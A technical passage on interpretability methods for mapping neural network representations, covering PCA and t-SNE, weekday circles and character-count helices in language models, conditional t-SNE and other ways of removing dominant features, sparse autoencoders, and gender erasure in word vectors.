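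Hoyt and Owen reduce the search by giving each class its own axis, the first principal component of that class's representations. An analyst can plot any two classes against each other and add new images without moving the old ones. In their CIFAR-10 network, trucks lay on the positive side of the car axis at layer 30 and on the negative side by layer 46, because the layers in between had pushed the two classes apart. The axes need not be at right angles, so distances are somewhat distorted. The same axes can rank images from most to least typical of their class. The extremes of the ranking for bags showed the same two kinds that t-SNE had separated, and ranking sandals also revealed two very different kinds.

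### Circles and curves in language models

A network may represent naturally ordered quantities along a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The first two principal components of a model's activations on ordinary text would probably not show this circle, since weekdays are rare and account for little of the variance.

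Engels and colleagues applied PCA to a small part of the representation. They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to write each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and rebuilt the representations from one group of similar directions at a time. For one group in GPT-2, the second and third components showed the seven days in order around a circle. The first component measured the overall strength of the signal, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Other groups represented the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century.

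Careful choice of inputs can also make one feature dominate a linear projection. Engels and colleagues gave two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which differ only in the day and the number. At many layers, the weekdays formed a circle in the first two principal components of the vectors for the day's name, because almost everything else was held constant.

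They then tested whether the models use the circle. They moved the representation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 also has a circle of weekdays but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a clear shape in a plot does not prove that a model can calculate with it.

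In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a longer curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They studied how it places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They averaged the representations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages formed a twisting curve like a helix.

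The 95% refers to differences between the averages. Averaging removes most of the variation in single representations that comes from the word, the topic and much else. PCA can also add twists. Gurnee and colleagues projected 150 artificial points on a circle, each similar only to its near neighbours, onto the top five components and got a rippled curve. In the model, however, the six components captured all but 5% of the variance, so most of the twisting is in the averages themselves.

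Interventions again provided the stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count within the six dimensions, and the model changed its prediction about the line break. Removing these dimensions mainly hurt predictions where a line break came next.

t-SNE might show such a curve intact, but its loss does little to prevent a tear. Suppose 1,500 points lie evenly around a loop, each linked equally to its 15 nearest neighbours on either side. There are 22,500 linked pairs, and cutting the loop at one place separates only 120 of them, or 0.5%. The loss also penalizes long distances only weakly, so a loop that starts out badly folded may never close. Starting from PCA solved this for Kobak and Linderman's noisy circle, which lay in the first two components. It would not help with a circle that lies in later ones,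 as the weekday circle probably does in ordinary text.

The weekdays are also hard for t-SNE because they form seven separate groups. If the data include many sentences about each day, the affinities between Monday and Tuesday are close to zero, and t-SNE could draw the seven clusters in any order. A linear plot keeps the order because it uses the distances between groups as well as within them. It also shows intermediate cases. In Mistral 7B, phrases for a time very early in a day fell towards the previous day on the circle, and phrases for a time very late in a day fell towards the next.

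Even an unbroken t-SNE map would lose some of the geometry that the model uses. It could keep all the counts in order but straighten the helix into a smooth line. Gurnee and colleagues found attention components that in effect rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near. These angles and rotations are visible in a linear projection but have no counterpart in a t-SNE map. For the same reason, Ning and colleagues used PCA rather than UMAP to plot GPT-2's representation of position in a text, which also forms a helix.

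These objections follow from how t-SNE works and from tests on artificial data, but they do not mean that t-SNE will break every curve. Power and colleagues' map of modular addition, for example, kept its circle. Linear plots also have a drawback, because the analyst has to find the right subspace first. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress with linear probes because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They recognised the character count only after a method similar to a sparse autoencoder found features that were active at particular positions in a line.

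## Experiments on removing dominant features before mapping

If a dominant feature hides a weaker one, an analyst can remove the dominant feature and map the data again. This should work in the earlier illustration with unequal gaps, where, with ten easy features, the hard feature barely affected which points were neighbours. Each easy feature lies along its own direction, so setting every point's position along those ten directions to zero would leave two clusters of about 500 points, one for each hard value. About 99% of a typical point's affinity would then go to points with the same hard value, up from 55%, and t-SNE could separate the two clusters.

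Features in a real network rarely lie along ten known directions at right angles, so researchers have tried to remove them by changing t-SNE's loss, the distances it starts from, or the representations themselves.

### Discounting known labels

Kang, García García and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional t-SNE*, changed the loss. The analyst gives each point a label for the known feature, such as a text's language, and the method largely stops rewarding the map for keeping points with the same label together. The original affinities p(i, j) stay as they are. In the loss, a new quantity r(i, j) replaces the map affinity q(i, j):

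r(i, j) = α q(i, j) / U if i and j have the same label,

r(i, j) = β q(i, j) / U if they have different labels.

U normalizes the values of r so that they add up to 1. The user picks a β below 1, and α follows from αs + β(1 − s) = 1, where s is the share of pairs with the same label. If α and β are both 1, the method is ordinary t-SNE.

Suppose 1,000 points have five equally common labels, so that s is about 0.2. With β at 0.01, a value Kang and colleagues recommend, α is about 5. A pair with the same label then reaches the same r as a pair with different labels at about 1/500 of the map affinity. Neighbours with the same label can therefore sit far apart, while neighbours with different labels have to sit close together. Attraction stays the same, but repulsion becomes stronger between points that share a label and weaker between points that don't.

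Kang and colleagues ran a test on 1,000 artificial points with ten dimensions. Four dimensions divided the points into five clusters, two others divided them into four clusters, and the rest were noise. Ordinary t-SNE mainly showed the five clusters. When the researchers supplied the labels for the five clusters, the new map showed the four clusters. When they supplied the labels for every combination of the two groupings, the map showed only noise.

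Kang and colleagues also mapped 500,000 Facebook users in the United States, each represented by 128 numbers computed from the pages and groups the user followed. Most clusters in the t-SNE map matched geographical regions. With region as the known label, a new cluster appeared whose members had been scattered across the first map. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish these users from everyone else and, from its largest weights, found that the users tended to follow pages about horse riding. Nobody had planted this group in the data, so the example is closer to real exploration than the artificial test, but there was no known answer to check it against.

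### When all the neighbours share a label

In *Revised Conditional t-SNE*, Heiter, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that conditional t-SNE fails when the known labels divide the data too cleanly, which is when an analyst most needs it. Their example had 1,500 points with two known groups and three hidden ones, which made six clusters averaging 250 points. At a perplexity of 30, the program keeps affinities only to each point's 90 nearest neighbours, and in this example all 90 had the same known label as the point itself.

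No attraction was left between the two known groups. The weaker repulsion still let their clusters move over one another, but nothing determined which clusters should join, and the map merged the wrong hidden groups. An analyst who did not know the correct grouping could not have detected the mistake from the map.

Keeping the affinities between all pairs of points barely changed the result, because affinities between the known groups were too small to affect it. Raising the perplexity added more distant neighbours but reduced locality, and the map showed two clusters instead of three.

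The revised method makes two changes. It looks for neighbours with the same label and neighbours with different labels separately, and keeps equal numbers of each. It then reweights the original affinities instead of the map affinities:

r(j|i) = β p(j|i) / N for the same label, and α p(j|i) / N for a different label,

where N makes the affinities from point i add up to 1. After that, t-SNE runs as usual. On the artificial data, this recovered the three hidden groups and mixed the two known ones as thoroughly as chance.

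β is hard to choose. Suppose neighbours with different labels account for one millionth of a point's affinity. If α is a million times β, their share rises to about half, which is a reasonable balance. But if such neighbours account for a thousandth of another point's affinity, the same setting raises their share to 99.9%, and that point loses almost all information about neighbours with its own label.

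This may explain the mixed results on real data. Heiter and colleagues mapped 14,890 human pancreas cells measured with five technologies, and tried to remove the differences between technologies so that cells would group by type. Even after an adjustment for the intended mixing of labels, the chance-corrected share of neighbours kept fell from 0.44 with t-SNE to 0.30 with the original conditional method and 0.24 with the revised one. The original method kept neighbourhoods better than the revised one, but it also mixed up more cells of different types.

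The original method worked better here than on the artificial data because many cells already had neighbours from other technologies. Cells from one technology had an average of 68 such neighbours among their nearest 150. Cells from another had an average of 10 and a median of zero, and the original method placed them almost at random. The original method needs neighbours with a different label, so an analyst can check whether most points have any before choosing it.

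The revised method can also introduce patterns. In one variant, a few outlying cells accounted for nearly all the affinity of many others, which produced circular patterns in the map.

### Known distances instead of labels

Some features, such as an object's angle or a word's position in a text, vary continuously, and dividing them into labelled bins discards the order of the bins and the differences within each. *Factoring Out Prior Knowledge from Low-Dimensional Embeddings* (Heiter, Fischer and Vreeken, 2021) instead lets the analyst describe the known feature with a table of distances between inputs, such as differences in angle.

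They proposed two methods. JEDI computes a second set of affinities from these known distances and rewards the map for differing from them:

loss = (mismatch with the data's affinities) − (mismatch with the known feature's affinities).

JEDI measures the first mismatch with the usual Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence has no upper limit, so if it were also used for the second mismatch, the program could keep lowering the loss by moving the map away from the known feature, however poorly the map fit the data. For the second mismatch, JEDI therefore compares each set of affinities with a blend of the two, which keeps that mismatch below a fixed limit.

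Confetti changes the distances before any mapping starts. It scales both sets of distances to a maximum of 1 and computes

new distance = d(i, j) − (λ/2) z(i, j) + λ

for each pair of different points. Here d is the distance in the data, z is the distance in the known feature and λ sets how much to remove. Suppose λ is 1 and the known feature is colour. Two flowers of the same colour at a distance of 0.4 end up 1.4 apart. Two flowers at a distance of 0.6 whose colours differ by 0.8 end up 0.6 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.2 apart, so the pair with different colours is now the closer one. Adding λ to every distance ensures that the results still obey the triangle inequality. Any method that accepts distances can then draw the map.

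Both methods revealed the hidden clusters in a set of 2,000 artificial points with one obvious and one hidden grouping. Conditional t-SNE did worst, although it used the true labels of the obvious grouping. Heiter, Fischer and Vreeken then mapped 1,000 photographs of 25 kinds of flower, which t-SNE had grouped mainly by colour. After they removed colour, flowers with spiky petals gathered on one side of the map and those with rounded petals on the other.

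Removing colour was easier in the flower test than it would be in a neural network, because the distances in the flower data were the sum of four tables and the methods removed one of those tables, the colour table. In a network, an analyst's measure of colour may match the network's representation only roughly, and whatever does not match stays in the distances.

The methods also differed on real data from blood and spinal fluid, where the known feature was the activity of the genes that identify cell types. Confetti combined with UMAP took 10 minutes and separated the cells by tissue and by laboratory batch. JEDI took 100 hours and showed no clear groups.

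### Suppressing language in text representations

Another option is to edit the representation rather than t-SNE. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *LANGSAE Editing* for a model that turns texts in many languages into vectors of 1,024 numbers for search. Because the vectors encode a text's language as well as its meaning, a search in Chinese tends to return Chinese passages even when passages in other languages are more relevant.

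They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 262,144 directions. For each of ten languages, they looked for directions active in at least 99.9% of the texts. To edit a vector, they switched off the directions specific to its language and those that met this threshold in several languages, then rebuilt the vector from the rest.

A t-SNE map of the unedited vectors, with 1,000 texts per language, showed different languages in visibly separate regions. The separation was just as clear or clearer when Kim and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from only the language directions, but the languages mixed together when they removed those directions. t-SNE arranged each map independently, so the maps can be compared only by how much neighbouring points mix.

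As a check that does not depend on the maps, the table gives average search scores on two sets of translated passages. A score of 1 means the search ranked all the relevant passages, in every language, above the rest.

| Vectors used for search | Belebele | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| Top principal components removed | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Rebuilt by the SAE, nothing switched off | 0.541 | 0.720 |
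| Language directions switched off | 0.653 | 0.861 |

Rebuilding the vectors does little by itself (third row), so the improvement comes from switching off the chosen directions. Removing the directions of greatest variance (second row) helped searches in Chinese on Belebele (from 0.340 to 0.418) but hurt those in Arabic (from 0.485 to 0.419), and the average barely changed. This is relevant to PCA because the feature that determines which points are neighbours need not be the one that dominates the top components.

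The editing reduced the preference for the query's language but did not eliminate it. Among the irrelevant passages that Chinese queries returned from Belebele, the share in Chinese fell from 98% to 40%. Since the collection was balanced across ten languages, a search with no language preference would return about 10% in Chinese. The method also requires knowing the language of every text, both to find the directions and to decide which ones to switch off.

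### Separating slow features from fast ones

Sparse autoencoders can also split a representation into parts without labels for the features. The topic of a text usually stays the same from word to word, while the part of speech often changes. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They reserved 20% of the autoencoder's directions for high-level features and trained these to respond similarly to adjacent tokens (words or word fragments) of the same text and differently to tokens from other texts. The remaining directions had to account for whatever the high-level ones missed.

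They then mapped the small language model Pythia-160M's representations of the last 20 tokens of exam questions. The tokens clustered by subject and by question when mapped with the high-level directions, but more by part of speech when mapped with the others. A standard type of SAE also gave a map organised mainly by part of speech, so an analyst who saw only that map might have concluded that the model hardly represented the subject.

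The clusters by question partly result from the training, which rewarded similarity between adjacent tokens. The clusters by subject are more informative, because nothing in the training linked two different questions on the same subject. Bhalla and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's activations. These probes predicted the subject and the question better than probes on standard SAEs did, and they predicted parts of speech as well or nearly as well.

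Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, did not fix in advance which directions should change slowly. Each direction has a stored value that combines the past with the present:

stored value now = λ × (previous stored value) + (1 − λ) × (current activation).

The SAE learns a separate λ for each direction while it learns to reconstruct the representations. At a λ of 0.9, the contribution of a single activation halves after about seven tokens. The SAE learned a small λ for most directions and a large one for a few.

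Luo and colleagues mapped only the slowest 1% of directions, 164 out of 16,384, and this map separated five exam subjects more clearly than a map of the model's own representations did. As they widened the set to the slowest 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the subjects gradually mixed, until the last map looked about as mixed as one from a standard SAE. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar result when they added easy features to their small networks, but Luo and colleagues took their features from a language model trained on ordinary text.

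Some of the separation comes from storing past activations, which makes nearby tokens in a text look alike. In a text spliced from four subjects, the current activations of the slow directions were hardly more similar within a subject than between subjects (0.17 against 0.14). For the stored values, the difference was 0.57. A linear probe gives better evidence that the slow directions encode the subject, because Luo and colleagues tested it on documents it had not seen. Given only the slowest directions, it predicted the subject nearly as well as a probe given directions chosen using subject labels.

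The two papers disagree about Temporal SAEs. Luo and colleagues trained their own versions and found that the high-level directions separated the subjects only weakly in t-SNE maps. Both teams judged the maps by eye, and each favoured its own method, so the probes are a better basis for comparison.

### Gender in word vectors

All these methods raise the question of how to tell whether a feature is really gone. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two methods for removing gender stereotypes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from large amounts of text. One method, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, finds a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then moves every word that is not inherently gendered to zero along that direction, so "nurse" and "captain" fall on the same point when plotted along it. The other method trains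 the vectors to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-associated and the 500 most female-associated words in the original vectors. They sorted the edited vectors of these words into two clusters with k-means, without using gender labels. K-means assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they stop moving. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly associated words and tested it on 4,000 others.

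| Method | Clusters matching gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction set to zero | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Gender coordinate dropped | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The clusters remained because removing one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A linear plot in which two groups coincide therefore does not prove that the feature is gone, even if the plot uses the direction that defines it.

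The structure that remained may partly reflect topics associated with gender. The strongly associated words included "teammates" and "knee surgery" on the male side and "watercolors" and "diets" on the female side, so a cluster of sports words would also match gender. Gonen and Goldberg count such associations as part of the bias. An analyst looking for hidden features in a network has to decide whether to treat correlated features like these as remnants of the removed feature or as the features to study next.

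Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed gender more thoroughly. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the directions it used, and repeated the process on what was left, for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance, but a small nonlinear network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved similar protection against linear classifiers by removing a single, better-chosen direction. Clusters in the edited vectors then barely matched gender, scoring 0.53% on a scale where 100% is a perfect match. But about as much nonlinear information about gender remained as after the 35 rounds, so the absence of clusters matching a feature does not prove that the feature is gone either.

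More recent methods have the same limit. LEACE removes the information linear classifiers can use to detect a feature while changing the vectors as little as possible, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this holds exactly only for the data used to fit it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the feature from LEACE's output. Stronger removal can also damage other information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures this damage as the removal proceeds.

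Mapping does not require removing the dominant feature completely, only enough that it no longer determines which points are neighbours. But if a new cluster appears, the analyst should check that it is not a remnant of that feature.

### What a linear probe can find directly

An analyst who already suspects a particular feature can test for it with a linear probe, without removing the dominant features first. The probe learns one weight per unit from labelled examples and predicts the feature from the weighted sum. It can give a large weight to a direction with little variance and ignore the dominant ones, whereas t-SNE's distances include every direction at its original scale. In the illustration with ten easy features, a probe would predict the hard feature perfectly, because a flat boundary completely separates its two values.

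A linear probe on 512 units can usually fit any labels for 500 inputs, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new inputs is informative. The analyst should also run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison, since a linear classifier could decode Lampinen and colleagues' easy feature from the network even before training.

A linear probe can fail to find a feature that a nonlinear method can still recover, as happened with gender. Even when a probe succeeds, it takes an intervention to establish that the network uses the feature.

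### Features without a name

The main advantage of removing features and mapping again is that it can reveal a feature nobody has labeled. Removal needs labels or known directions only for the features that hide it, whereas a probe needs labels for the feature itself. An analyst can identify a text's language and remove that feature without knowing what the next map will show, as happened with the horse riders on Facebook.

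Removal can also proceed in stages. Kang and colleagues suggest naming the clusters in one map, supplying those names as known labels for the next, and continuing until nothing new appears. However, a cluster in an early map may be an artefact, and every later map then depends on it.

Conditional t-SNE also becomes less effective as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so in a sample of 1,000 inputs, most would share their full combination with few or no other inputs, leaving the method almost no pairs to discount. Removing ten directions from a layer of 512 units is still practical if each feature lies mostly along one direction, though gender in word vectors did not.

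Unsupervised methods such as Persistent SAEs don't need the features to be named, but they can separate features only by the property they were built to use. Two features that both last for a whole document would end up in the same slow group, and one could still hide the other. None of these methods can target a dominant feature that has no name and no known property that sets it apart.

### A checking procedure

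These results suggest the following steps for an unfamiliar layer:

1. Colour the map by every known feature of the inputs, as de Bodt and colleagues recommend.
2. Remove the feature that best matches the largest clusters. If it has labels, first count how many of each point's neighbours have a different label, since the original conditional t-SNE needs some.
3. Map the edited data again with the same settings. Make a control map as well, with the same number of random directions removed or with the SAE's reconstruction left unedited. A cluster that also appears in the control does not depend on the removal.
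4. Vary the perplexity and the random seed. Distrust a cluster that appears in only one run, unless it is much smaller than the perplexity in the others.
5. Return to the original representations. Train a linear probe to recognise the new cluster, apply it to inputs that were not in any map, and read through the inputs with the highest and lowest scores to work out what the feature is. A probe can also separate two halves of a continuous range, so plot the scores of the new inputs and look for a gap between the groups.
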